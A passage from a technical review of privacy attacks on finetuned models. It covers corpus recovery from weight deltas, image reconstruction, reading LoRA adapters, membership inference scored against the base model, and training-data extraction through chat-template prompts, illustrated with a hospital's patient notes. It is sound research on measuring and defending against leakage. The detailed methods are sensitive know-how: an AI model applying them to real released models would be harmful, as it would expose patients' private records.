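In the main tests, the hidden corpus contained 10,000 labelled texts, and the finetuned model was GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). SELECT chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the researchers trained a new model on them. The table shows how often the new model classified texts correctly.

| Hidden corpus | Random passages | Highest individual scores | SELECT | True corpus |
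|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 65.6% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40.2% | 20.5% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews) | 55.2% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

On AG News, SELECT closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the true corpus. On the other two datasets, it closed less than half. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers trained for 100 passes and chose the best version using a validation set, which an outsider might not have.

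The public collection also has to contain suitable text. In a separate comparison, accuracy on AG News was 79% when SELECT chose from Wikipedia passages and 36% when it chose from film reviews. An outsider who has already learned the topic from activation differences can pick a better collection.

The method worked less well when the hidden training had used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, but it still did better than random text. In a test on a Llama model with one billion parameters, the chosen texts gave a perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) of 1.97 with plain gradient descent, 2.15 with Adam, and 2.44 with AdamW, a common variant that also shrinks the weights at every step. Random text gave 3.42.

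#### How little of the corpus they contained

Morris and colleagues also tried SELECT on Llama models finetuned to continue ordinary web text. To compare the chosen texts with the hidden ones, they turned each text into a vector representing its meaning and computed the transport distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of vectors into the other. They also measured how much the vocabularies of the two sets of texts overlapped.

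| Training text | Perplexity, 3B model | Perplexity, 1B model | Transport distance, 3B | Vocabulary overlap, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.31 | 4.15 | 1.331 | 85.1% |
| Lowest perplexity | 2.76 | 2.63 | 1.331 | 85.0% |
| SELECT | 2.30 | 2.61 | 1.329 | 85.0% |
| True corpus | 2.01 | 2.15 | – | – |

With the larger model, SELECT's texts were much more useful than random ones but hardly any closer to the hidden corpus. The measures can detect real recovery, since in a separate check the distance fell to 0.685 and the overlap rose to 100% as the researchers gradually replaced the chosen texts with true ones. They attribute the small differences in the web-text experiment to the public and hidden texts already being very similar. The paper contradicts itself about whether the hidden set was web pages from MSMARCO or Wikipedia passages, but the conclusion is the same either way. On AG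 News, where the two sets differed more, SELECT reduced the distance only from 1.11 to 1.07.

With the smaller model, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity worked almost as well as SELECT, so the weight difference added little.

An outsider who uses SELECT therefore gets some of the corpus's usefulness but not its contents. This helps only in training another model, since the outsider already has the finetuned one.

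The risk is different if the public collection contains some of the hidden finetuning texts. When Morris and colleagues mixed these texts into the collection, SELECT's results improved as the share of finetuning texts rose from about 10% to 90%. They conclude that an attacker may be able to locate finetuning data that is already public. But random selection would also pick more finetuning texts as their share rose, so the improvement is weak evidence that SELECT can distinguish them from other texts.

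### Recovering images

Researchers have rebuilt training images from the weights of small image classifiers, without comparing the weights with a base model. Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, relied on a theorem about simple networks trained until they classify every example correctly with growing confidence. For two classes, labelled $y_i=1$ or $y_i=-1$, the weights of such a network approach the form

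$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),$$

up to an overall scale, where $\Phi$ is the network's output and each $\lambda_i$ is zero or positive. The attacker searches for images and values of $\lambda_i$ that satisfy the equation. Only the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes have a $\lambda_i$ above zero, so the others leave no trace in it. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), which re-examines the attack, also notes this limit.

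The attack recovered dozens of nearly pixel-perfect images. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended it to more than two classes, with images of up to 32 by 32 pixels. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), attacks of this kind work only on training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly on very simple networks. The theorem doesn't cover networks with connections that skip layers, which modern language models have. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) leaves open whether such extraction works after training with Adam.

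Personalised image generators are much closer to the hospital's case. People finetune a public model on a few pictures of a pet or an artist's work and share the result online. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, compared such models with their bases to recover the pictures. These models make an image by starting from random noise, then predicting the noise and removing a little of it at each step. The method exaggerates the difference between the two models' noise predictions. Brzozowski and colleagues point out that their own formula for text uses the same arithmetic as an established technique for image generators. The image method generates 50 images for every training image, groups similar ones and keeps the most central image of each group.

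The table shows the share of training images recovered at a strict similarity threshold, with the share at a looser threshold in brackets. DreamBooth is a finetuning method that updates most of the model.

| Training images | Finetuning | Finetuned model alone | Compared with its base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 pictures of an object | DreamBooth | 15% (36%) | 25% (45%) |
| 4–6 pictures of an object | LoRA | 1% (5%) | 4% (18%) |
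| 10 works by an artist | DreamBooth | 3% (11%) | 6% (22%) |
| 10 works by an artist | LoRA | 0% (1%) | 1% (5%) |
| Models found on Hugging Face | DreamBooth | 4% (20%) | 13% (38%) |
| Models found on Hugging Face | LoRA | 0% (4%) | 2% (11%) |

Comparing the model with its base often doubled recovery, and this worked on models published by strangers. But the test finetunes were extreme, with about 200 training steps per image, and recovery fell as the number of images grew. The attack also assumes the outsider knows the number of training images and their caption. In a DreamBooth test on four artists, the success rate by the looser measure was 35% with the true caption and zero with no caption.

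### Reading text from a final weight delta

When the caption is unknown, Wu and colleagues try to recover it from the weights. Like *Watch the Weights*, their method relies on the fact that if training keeps feeding a matrix the same input, the change to the matrix indicates what that input was. All the images in each test had the same caption, so the outsider can search for the words that the changed matrices respond to most strongly. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) uses the same property to look for hidden concepts in image adapters.

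Decomposing the weight delta directly failed in most cases, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors from Adam and low-rank training. They had more success when they found the main direction in each model's weights separately and then took the difference. For the caption "art style of Fauvism henri matisse", this produced "henri paintings matisse". With recovered captions, the success rate for images was 15% by the looser measure. When they expanded the Matisse caption into a long description, the method returned unrelated words.

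The closest test on language models is *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used skill documents, which are instructions to a model for a task such as reviewing code and often run to a thousand words or more. They turned each document into a LoRA adapter, then tried to reconstruct the document from the adapter and its base model. They scored each attempt by the share of the original's key instructions it contained.

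One method used a trained network to convert the adapter's weights into a prompt for a language model, which then wrote the document. It recovered 22.7% of the instructions with the correct adapter and 22.5% with the adapter for a different document, so the language model was evidently writing what such documents usually contain. By the researchers' measure, the adapter contributed about one bit of information per thousand tokens, while identifying one of the 11,000 training documents would take 13.4 bits.

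The researchers could identify individual words from an adapter's weights. After removing what all the adapters had in common, they listed the words that each adapter's output directions favoured most. Of the top 40, 73% occurred in the adapter's own document, compared with 11% in other documents. A trained classifier also matched each of 37 test adapters to the right document among 237. A company could use such a classifier to check whether an adapter was trained on one of its own documents, but neither method reconstructs a document that an outsider doesn't already have.

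Running the adapter worked much better. The researchers attached it to its base model and added a second small adapter, trained only to make the combined model write out the document. This recovered 39% to 44% of the instructions, compared with less than 2% when they used the wrong adapter. However, the original did not support 39% of what the model wrote.

How much this method recovered depended on what the adapter had learned to produce:

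| What the adapter learned | Instructions recovered |
|---|---|
| To recite the document (rank 64) | 90–93% |
| To answer requests as the document instructs, without seeing its text | 1–2% |

The adapters in the second row had learned from the documents, since they gave the model about half the benefit of having the document in its prompt, but they had never been trained to write the text. An adapter's behaviour could still reveal unusual rules. Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to play a text-based household game with one pointless habit, such as checking the inventory just before winning. An AI agent that ran the base and adapted models side by side described the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions.

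A hospital that trains on complete notes is closer to the first row, because its model learns to write the notes. If the hospital trains its model to write only the doctors' answers, the patients' questions are closer to the second row. But 90% is far too high an estimate for either case. Each reciting adapter held a single document that it could reproduce perfectly, and the method for reading it had been trained on thousands of other documents paired with their adapters. A hospital's adapter would hold traces of hundreds of thousands of notes, most of which it could not reproduce.

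## Testing whether a given record was in the corpus

An outsider who already has a document can test whether it was in the finetuning corpus without reconstructing it. For example, someone with a copy of a patient's discharge letter can run the finetuned model and its public base on it, then check whether finetuning improved the prediction more than it would have for an unseen letter. In one test, a 2026 attack used this method to identify two-thirds of the records in the corpus while wrongly flagging 1% of those outside it. On other data, the same attack did little better than guessing.

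### Subtracting the base model's loss

The simplest test labels a record a member if the finetuned model's loss on it is low. But stock phrases also have a low loss, whether or not they were in the corpus. Suppose the stranger has two letters:

| Letter | Base model's loss | Finetuned model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check-up, not in the corpus | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Rare disease, in the corpus | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

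The plain loss test picks the routine letter. Reference calibration corrects this mistake by subtracting the finetuned model's loss from the loss of a second model, the reference. With the base model as the reference, the score is

$$s(x) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(x) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}(x),$$

and a higher score means that the record is more likely a member. The letter about the rare disease now comes out ahead.

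The ideal reference would be a model trained on the whole corpus except the one record. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack approximates it by training many extra models on similar data, which takes a lot of compute for large language models and requires data that an outsider seldom has. The public base is free, uses the same vocabulary and was not trained on the private corpus. However, because it lacks the whole corpus rather than just the one record, the score also reflects what the model learned about discharge letters in general during finetuning. A letter from the same ward that was not in the corpus will therefore usually score above zero too.

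Even so, the base compares well with references that need extra training. Ilić and colleagues tested several references on a version of GPT-2 XL finetuned on news articles. Their attack had an AUC of 0.895 with the base as the reference and 0.891 with a model trained on the target's own output. The AUC fell to 0.789 with a smaller related model and to 0.591 with random weights. Ran and colleagues also found that the base generally worked better than models finetuned on other news or on the target's output.

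### How much the base adds

*LoRA-Leak*, by Ran and colleagues, measured how much access to the base model helps a range of attacks. The researchers finetuned the public models GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B on three datasets: AG News (news articles), OAsst (chatbot conversations) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They trained each model for three passes over 8,000 or 10,000 samples, then tried to tell 512 members of the training set from 512 non-members. The table gives some of the AUCs for Llama-2, first without the base and then with it.

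| Attack | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 → 0.705 | 0.530 → 0.583 | 0.600 → 0.609 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.613 → 0.718 | 0.500 → 0.646 | 0.551 → 0.646 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 → 0.765 | 0.687 → 0.721 | 0.689 → 0.775 |

The neighbourhood attack replaces random words in the record to create similar texts, then measures how much lower the model's loss is on the original. Min-K%++ scores each token by how many standard deviations its log-probability is above or below the average for all possible next tokens, then averages the lowest scores in the record. With the base model as a reference, Min-K%++ was the best attack on all three datasets.

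Using the public base helped in nearly every case, but how much depended on the attack. On the medical questions, it raised the AUC of Min-K%++ from 0.689 to 0.775, but that of the plain loss test by only 0.009. An attack based on gradient size did slightly worse with the base. The study reports only AUCs, so it doesn't show how many members an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

SPV-MIA combines the neighbourhood attack with a different reference model. The attacker prompts the finetuned model to write text, trains the reference model on that text, and runs the neighbourhood attack on both models. The membership score is the difference between the two results. This takes about 42 model runs per record, plus the training of the reference model.

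The base made a larger difference for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) finetuned two such models on 1,000 documents from each of six sources. Their attack finds the tokens that the base predicts least confidently, masks them all at once and compares how well the finetuned model and its base restore them. The average AUC was 0.902 for one model and 0.942 for the other. A version that uses only the finetuned model reached 0.609 and 0.638, but it also scores tokens differently, so the missing base may not explain the whole gap.

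### Looking at the tokens the model gets wrong

Ilić and colleagues also concentrate on tokens that are hard to predict. Their attack, EZ-MIA (for "error zone"), starts with the change in log-probability at each token of the record:

$$\delta_t = \log p_{\text{ft}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

It keeps only the error positions $\mathcal{E}$, where the finetuned model's most likely next token is not the actual one. It then adds up the increases and the decreases separately and divides one total by the other:

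$$P = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{E}} \max(\delta_t, 0), \qquad N = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{E}} \max(-\delta_t, 0), \qquad \text{EZ} = \frac{P}{N}.$$

Suppose "Hale began cisplatin in March" is in the corpus and "Shaw began cisplatin in June" is not. The table shows the probabilities before and after finetuning, counting each word as one token.

| Word | Member | $\delta_t$ | Non-member | $\delta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
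| Hale / Shaw | 0.001 → 0.002 | +0.69 | 0.002 → 0.001 | −0.69 |
| began | 0.10 → 0.05 | −0.69 | 0.10 → 0.05 | −0.69 |
| cisplatin | 0.02 → 0.08 | +1.39 | 0.02 → 0.08 | +1.39 |
| in | 0.60 → 0.75 | not counted | 0.60 → 0.75 | not counted |
| March / June | 0.05 → 0.10 | +0.69 | 0.05 → 0.10 | +0.69 |

The finetuned model predicts "in" correctly, so the attack ignores it. The score is the total of the increases divided by the total of the decreases, which is 2.77/0.69 = 4 for the member and 2.08/1.39 = 1.5 for the non-member. A threshold of 2 would separate them. The probability of "cisplatin" rises fourfold in both sentences because the ward uses the drug all the time, so only the surname helps identify the member.

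Dividing $P$ by $N$ also makes different kinds of text comparable. Probabilities change more in a text full of rare words, whether or not it is a member. If every change were ten times larger, a plain sum would be too, but the ratio would stay the same.

The test uses error positions because training usually raises the correct token's logit more there. Each training step pushes that logit up in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the token. Using the base model's probabilities, the push in the example is 0.98 for "cisplatin" and 0.40 for "in". Non-members get no direct push, so their probabilities change only through what the model learns from other texts. In one finetuned GPT-2 model, the correct token moved up the model's ranking at 69% of error positions in members and 52% in non-members. Where the model was right, the figures were 32% and 28%.

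The main tests used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The researchers finetuned for three passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation texts, which limits overfitting. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Model and data | Plain loss | Loss minus base | SPV-MIA | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 4.1% | 5.2% | 17.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2, AG News | 2.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 39.4% |
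| Llama-2-7B, AG News | 1.6% | 3.8% | 15.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, WikiText | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

When GPT-2 was finetuned on WikiText, a set of encyclopedia articles, EZ-MIA found 14.0% of the finetuning records at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while SPV-MIA found under 2%. The GPT-2 results are high partly because the researchers updated all of its weights, whereas they trained Llama-2 with LoRA, which generally leaks less.

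Subtracting the two models' losses found few extra members in these tests. The base model evidently contains useful information, but averaging the change in loss over the whole record discards much of it.

### Why the average hides members

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) finetuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 educational texts and compared its loss with the base model's on over 10 million tokens. Finetuning lowered the average loss per token by 0.393 for members (texts in the finetuning set) and by 0.331 for non-members. The improvement on non-members was therefore about five-sixths as large as the improvement on members.

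The tokens whose probability rose most after finetuning were the least useful for distinguishing members from non-members. They were words typical of the whole corpus, which appear in both groups, and a few of them can dominate a record's average. Members and non-members differed most clearly in the tokens that finetuning had made *less* likely. To raise the probability of the corpus's typical words, a model has to lower the probability of others, and it lowered them less in texts it had trained on.

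The researchers therefore replaced the average with a vote. Their attack slides a window of $w$ tokens along the record and counts how often the base model has the higher loss:

$$T(w) = \frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\left(\ell_j^{\text{base}} - \ell_j^{\text{ft}}\right) > 0\right].$$

$n$ is the number of tokens, $\ell_j$ is the loss on token $j$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The final score averages $T(w)$ over several window sizes. Even a very large improvement on one word can change the votes of only the windows that contain it. The vote had an average AUC of 0.839 over eleven datasets, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen older attacks. It raised the TPR at 1% FPR from 5.2% to 14.6%.

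Other results also support limiting the influence of single tokens. Jun and No cap each token's contribution at a probability ratio of 1.5. When Ilić and colleagues replaced their ratio with the share of error positions where the probability rose, the AUC increased from 0.895 to 0.904, but they kept the ratio for its theoretical grounding. The choice of positions seems to matter more than the formula, since using the positions that the model got right reduced the AUC to 0.797.

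### When the base makes the test worse

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which an attacker would have done better without using the base model. Lu, Chi and colleagues finetuned three models for two passes on several datasets, including medical instructions with answers (MedInstruct) and news articles with summaries (CNN-DM). The table shows the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR).

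| Starting model | Medical, plain loss | Medical, with base | News, plain loss | News, with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.6% | 7.8% | 8.8% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.6% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 27.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 16.8% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 19.1% |

Using the public base model made the test much worse on the medical set for both Llama models but better for Pythia, so the dataset alone can't explain the drop. On the news summaries, using the base helped every time. Both tests failed on the third set, conversations between patients and doctors, which is the closest of the three to a hospital's data. With the first model, they found 4.2% and 1.8% of the members.

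Chance may explain part of the reversal. There were only 500 non-members, so an FPR of 1% allows five false alarms, and the threshold depends on the scores of a handful of texts. The AUCs, which depend on all the texts, differ much less. For the first model on the medical set, they were 0.907 for plain loss and 0.885 with the base.

Subtracting the finetuned model's loss from the base's can also cause systematic errors when finetuning teaches a layout the base doesn't expect. Suppose a non-member has this layout, and its loss is 3.0 on the base and 1.5 on the finetuned model. A member with a familiar layout has losses of 1.2 and 0.5. The finetuned model's loss alone correctly ranks the member as more likely to be in the corpus, but the calibrated scores, 1.5 for the non-member and 0.7 for the member, reverse the order. Ilić and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own attack. Its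 false positives were mostly short texts on which the base had done unusually badly. They averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members.

Length is another possible cause. Lu and colleagues define the calibrated score as a difference in total log-probability, without dividing by the number of tokens. If their code does the same, a long non-member whose tokens each became slightly more probable could outscore a short member.

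An outsider can easily run both tests but doesn't know of any records that were in the corpus, so they can't check which test works. They could finetune the base model on similar public text and see which test works better on the resulting model.

#### Measuring the room left for improvement

Lu and colleagues propose an attack that uses the finetuned model without the base. It relies on diminishing returns: further training on a record lowers the loss less if the model has already trained on it. When they briefly trained a finetuned model on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the loss fell by 0.125 on the members and by 0.368 on the non-members.

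To avoid further training, the attack puts a hint in the prompt, such as a copy of the true answer with some of its words masked. It measures how much the hint raises the log-probability of the answer $y$ to the question $x$, and keeps the largest gain over several hints $C$:

$$g(x,y) = \max_C \left[\log p_{\text{ft}}(y \mid C, x) - \log p_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

A small gain suggests that the record was in the corpus. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct found 32.6% of members in the medical instructions, 51.8% in the news summaries and 17.2% in the patient conversations. For Pythia on the news summaries, it did worse than calibration with the base model, which the researchers attribute to Pythia's weaker ability to use information in its prompt. The hints only roughly imitate a training step. An outsider with the weights could run a real training step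 instead, but this would take more computation.

### How many flagged records are members

Suppose an outsider runs EZ-MIA on 100,000 candidate records, of which 1,000 are in the corpus. If the attack achieves the TPR of 46.7% measured for Llama-2 on AG News at an FPR of 1%, it flags 467 members and 990 of the 99,000 non-members. Only about a third of the flagged records were in the corpus.

At an FPR of 0.1%, the same attack found 14.6% of the members. At that rate, the outsider would correctly flag 146 records and wrongly flag 99. About 60% of the flagged records would be members, but the outsider would miss the other 854 members.

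The result also depends on what the outsider knew beforehand. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the TPR divided by the FPR, the ratio that differential privacy limits:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Here the ratio is 46.7. For a record picked from the 100,000, a flag raises the odds that it was in the corpus from 1:99 to about 1:2. If the stranger already thinks there is a 50% chance that the neighbour's letter was in the corpus, a flag raises that to about 98%. The attack is much more dangerous to someone the stranger already suspects of being a patient than to a random member of the public. The absence of a flag lowers the 50% only to 35%.

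Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, warn that when members are rare, an attack with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. In Ilić and colleagues' results on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.886 on one eight-billion-parameter model but found only 3.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 of the 100,000 candidates were members, that would mean 33 correct flags and 990 false alarms.

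The paper doesn't explain the gap. One possible explanation is that people quote and forward emails, so some emails outside the corpus repeat text that is in it and score as highly as members. Copying between doctors' notes could have the same effect with a hospital's model. Such a false alarm would still reveal that the corpus contains much of the flagged text.

The outsider must also choose a threshold. Researchers can set it at exactly 1% FPR because they know which test records are non-members. An outsider would have to estimate it from letters that can't have been in the corpus, perhaps from other hospitals. If those letters differ from the candidates, the actual FPR could be far from 1%.

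### Faults that distort the scores

A membership test is fair only if members and non-members are otherwise alike. Some studies break this condition by taking older texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in WikiMIA, a benchmark whose members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members are from 2023 or later. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any language model, found 94.7% of the members at an FPR of 5%. It beat the best attack WikiMIA's creators had proposed, so a high score on the benchmark may show only that an attack can tell old articles from new ones.

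Removing duplicates can introduce a subtler difference between members and non-members. Suppose a rare document occurs twice in a collection that is split into training and test halves. If both copies fall in the training half, deduplicating that half removes one. If both fall in the test half, and the researchers check that half only against the training data, both remain. Repeated documents are then more common among the non-members. On some parts of a benchmark built this way, a word-counting classifier distinguished members from non-members with an AUC of 0.86.

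Such differences can make an attack look worse as well as better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared carefully matched test sets with unmatched ones from the same sources. On one set of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the plain loss test's AUC by 0.29. It lowered the AUC of another attack, which compares the loss with the size of the compressed text, by 0.31. The largest change for any attack was 0.42.

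The main finetuning studies mostly avoid this fault because they split one dataset at random. But many of their datasets are public, so the test records may have been in the base model's pretraining data. If a member was in that data, the base already predicts it well, and finetuning improves the prediction less. The calibrated score would then understate the risk to private notes, which the base was never trained on. With plain loss, a non-member from the pretraining data can look like a member. When Lu and colleagues gradually replaced non-members with texts from Pythia's pretraining data, their attack's performance fell only slightly.

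Every attack looks good when a model is trained for too long. When Ran and colleagues finetuned their models for ten passes, the best AUC came close to 1.0 and the attacks' scores became hard to tell apart. On the chatbot conversations, the attacks that used the base model no longer did better than the others. The original results for SPV-MIA also came from models trained for ten passes, but Ran and colleagues consider three more realistic because performance on new text usually gets worse after that.

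The tests can also be easier than a real attack in less obvious ways. Ilić and colleagues joined texts, cut them into pieces of exactly 128 tokens, and tested the same pieces the model had trained on. A stranger with the neighbour's letter wouldn't know what came before it in the training data or where the hospital had cut it. The stranger's copy might also differ slightly from the hospital's. The study doesn't measure how much these differences would reduce accuracy.

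### Why pretraining data is harder to test

Attempts to identify which texts were in a model's pretraining data have mostly done poorly in fair tests. Wang and colleagues took Pythia models partway through training and compared texts the models had already seen with texts due to come later. Since the training order was random, the two groups were alike, and word-based classifiers could not separate them. The six attacks tested also failed, with every AUC between 0.487 and 0.513 (0.5 is chance) across five models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. More powerful attacks can succeed, but they require pretraining many reference models.

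Training set size accounts for part of the contrast with finetuning. Ilić and colleagues finetuned a model on larger and larger sets, and EZ-MIA's AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 texts to 0.724 with 250,000. A corpus like the 378,035 clinical notes in Ronaghi and colleagues' study might therefore be harder to test than most of the datasets here, unless the hospital made more passes over the notes in training or the notes repeat one another.

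But the kind of text also matters. Shi and colleagues tested 15 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the data from every stage of training. The best attack had an average AUC of only 0.68. The table shows the average AUC of the more effective attacks on different kinds of data.

| Training data | Stage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | Pretraining | 0.62 |
| User conversations with a chatbot | Finetuning | 0.62 |
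| Pairs of better and worse answers | Finetuning | 0.50 |
| School maths problems with worked solutions | Finetuning | 0.90 |

Maths problems of this kind were easier to detect than other records at every stage of training where they appeared. The later stage did not in itself make records easier to detect. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, since the maths problems in the table occurred 1.25 times each in the data on average, while the web pages occurred nine times.

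The chatbot conversations are the closest of these to an ordinary finetuning corpus. The AUC of 0.62 seems reassuringly low, but it measures what an outsider can learn from the released model alone. None of the 15 attacks compared that model with the version from before finetuning, which OLMo's developers also publish. An outsider with both models might do considerably better.

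## Getting the finetuned model to repeat its training examples

An outsider who doesn't have the neighbour's letter can't run a membership test on it, but they could generate letters with the hospital's model until it produces that one. Finetuned models reproduce some of their training text, but they also generate new text that looks just like it, and an outsider without the corpus can't easily tell the two apart. Comparing the finetuned model's output with the base model's helps in some of these attacks but adds almost nothing in others.

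### Prompting with the opening of a chat

A chat template is the set of special tokens that mark each turn in a chat model's conversations. Developers usually introduce these tokens after pretraining, when they train the model on example conversations. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, therefore reasoned that prompting a model with the tokens should make it repeat those examples. They gave an open model, OLMo 2 13B, only the tokens that open a user's turn, and it wrote a question and then answered it. An attacker can use this method without guessing the topic of the examples.

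OLMo's published finetuning data includes 939,000 question-answer pairs. The researchers generated a million outputs and matched each to the training example with the most similar embedding, a vector of length one that represents a text's meaning. They measured similarity by the dot product of the two embeddings, which is at most 1. They counted an output as memorised if its best match scored above 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples.

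The paper shows the million scores as a histogram but does not state what share passed the threshold. In a separate sample of 1,000 outputs, the average best match was 0.892, so a typical output scored below the threshold.

An outsider couldn't repeat the matching step because it requires the training data. They could instead score each output with both models, as in a membership test, and keep the outputs that finetuning made much more likely, but Barbero and colleagues did not try this.

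The base model would matter more if the hospital had started from a chat model. That model would already associate the template with its developer's example conversations, so the outputs could mix those conversations with the hospital's data. Giving the chat model the same prompt would show which kinds of output it produced before the hospital's training.

The prompt also has to match the layout of the training text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that placing a known passage inside a chat template makes models much less likely to continue it correctly. The template inserts an assistant marker between the passage and its continuation, where the training text had none. If the hospital trained on plain notes, the outsider should prompt with plain text.

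### Verbatim, near-verbatim and semantic copies

Researchers often measure copying by counting the single-character edits that turn one text into the other. For texts $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\text{edits}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)},$$

and a common threshold is 0.9. By this measure, almost none of 100,000 OLMo outputs were copies. But in one of them, the model had reproduced an exam question and its correct answer, changing only the wrong options. The edit similarity was 0.70, while the embedding similarity was 0.99. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching strings undercounts the extracted data by at least a factor of ten.

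That factor depends on what counts as a copy. One output that scored 0.95 was a problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall and grew more than her brother. In the training example, she was 55 inches tall and grew more than her sister. Another output asked for a list of numbers to be rounded to powers of two and scored 0.97, although its list was completely different from the training example's. A competitor who wants to train a model can ignore such changes, but for privacy, the names and numbers are what matter. Two discharge letters written from one template would probably also score highly, even if they were about different patients.

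| Kind of copy | In the hospital's case | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The letter word for word, or a patient's phone number | Exposes the patient directly |
| Near-verbatim | The letter with a date or dose changed | Usually still exposes the patient, and may add a false statement about them |
| Semantic | A new letter with the same structure and a similar case | Gives away the commercial value of the corpus |

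A semantic copy can harm a patient as much as an exact one if it puts the right name next to the right diagnosis. For personal data, counting the correct details is therefore better than scoring whole texts.

Exact matches can also be misleading. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, the researchers asked a finetuned mathematics model to repeat a word forever, a trick that had made other models output pretraining data. About 3% of 10,000 outputs shared a run of 25 tokens with the finetuning data. But over three-quarters of the matches were strings of answer options like "(a) 15 (b) 16 (c) 17", and none of the outputs really resembled a training example.

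### Memory or imitation

The main objection to Barbero and colleagues' result is that the model may produce close matches to its training examples by chance. A model trained on 939,000 examples learns what such examples look like, so a new one it generates may be very close to a real one, especially when the data contains many versions of the same problem. Their controls only partly address this.

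One control replaced the chat opening with the token that marks the start of a text. The average best match fell from 0.892 to 0.857, so the chat opening moves the output closer to the finetuning data. But it would do so whether the model was remembering examples or imitating their style.

A better control would compare the outputs with unseen examples from the same sources. If the outputs were just as close to those as to the training examples, the resemblance would be imitation. The paper doesn't make this comparison. It reports that the model reproduced examples more often when its earlier training data contained similar ones, so some of the apparent leak may not come from finetuning.

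The evidence is stronger for Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained from a Qwen2.5 base by reinforcement learning. This training rewards the model for answering maths problems correctly, but not for writing the questions. Yet the researchers found word-for-word training questions among 100,000 outputs, including a polynomial division with every coefficient correct. A model is unlikely to produce the same coefficients by chance.

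The model could still have seen the question in pretraining, which a comparison with the base model can help check. The researchers computed the probability of each training question under both models. Reinforcement learning had raised it for many questions, in some cases from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. If these are the probabilities after the same opening prompt, 100,000 outputs from the finetuned model would contain about one copy of such a question on average. The base model would need about a million times as many outputs. The researchers did not measure how much the probability of similar but unseen questions rose, so the increase may partly reflect a learned style.

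OLMo's outputs also included training questions, although developers commonly count only the answers in the loss. Barbero and colleagues suggest a reason. Let $Q$ be a question and $A$ its answer. One training step on the answer, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the log-probability of the question by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p(A \mid Q)^\top\, \nabla_\theta \log p(Q).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the answer makes the question more likely too. The researchers present this as speculation. If it is right, a hospital that trains only on doctors' answers can't assume that the patients' questions won't leak.

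Even if a finetuned model clearly recites a text, that doesn't prove the text was in the finetuning corpus. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained three large models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the finetuning data. Training only on Haruki Murakami's novels led them to recite books by other authors. The models had evidently learned the books earlier, and finetuning removed what had kept them from reproducing the text. An outsider who noticed only that the finetuned model recites a book and the original doesn't would wrongly conclude that the book was in the finetuning data. Measuring the probability that the original model assigns to the book's text might correct this mistake, since a model that already knows a passage should predict it well.

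### Training a new model on the output

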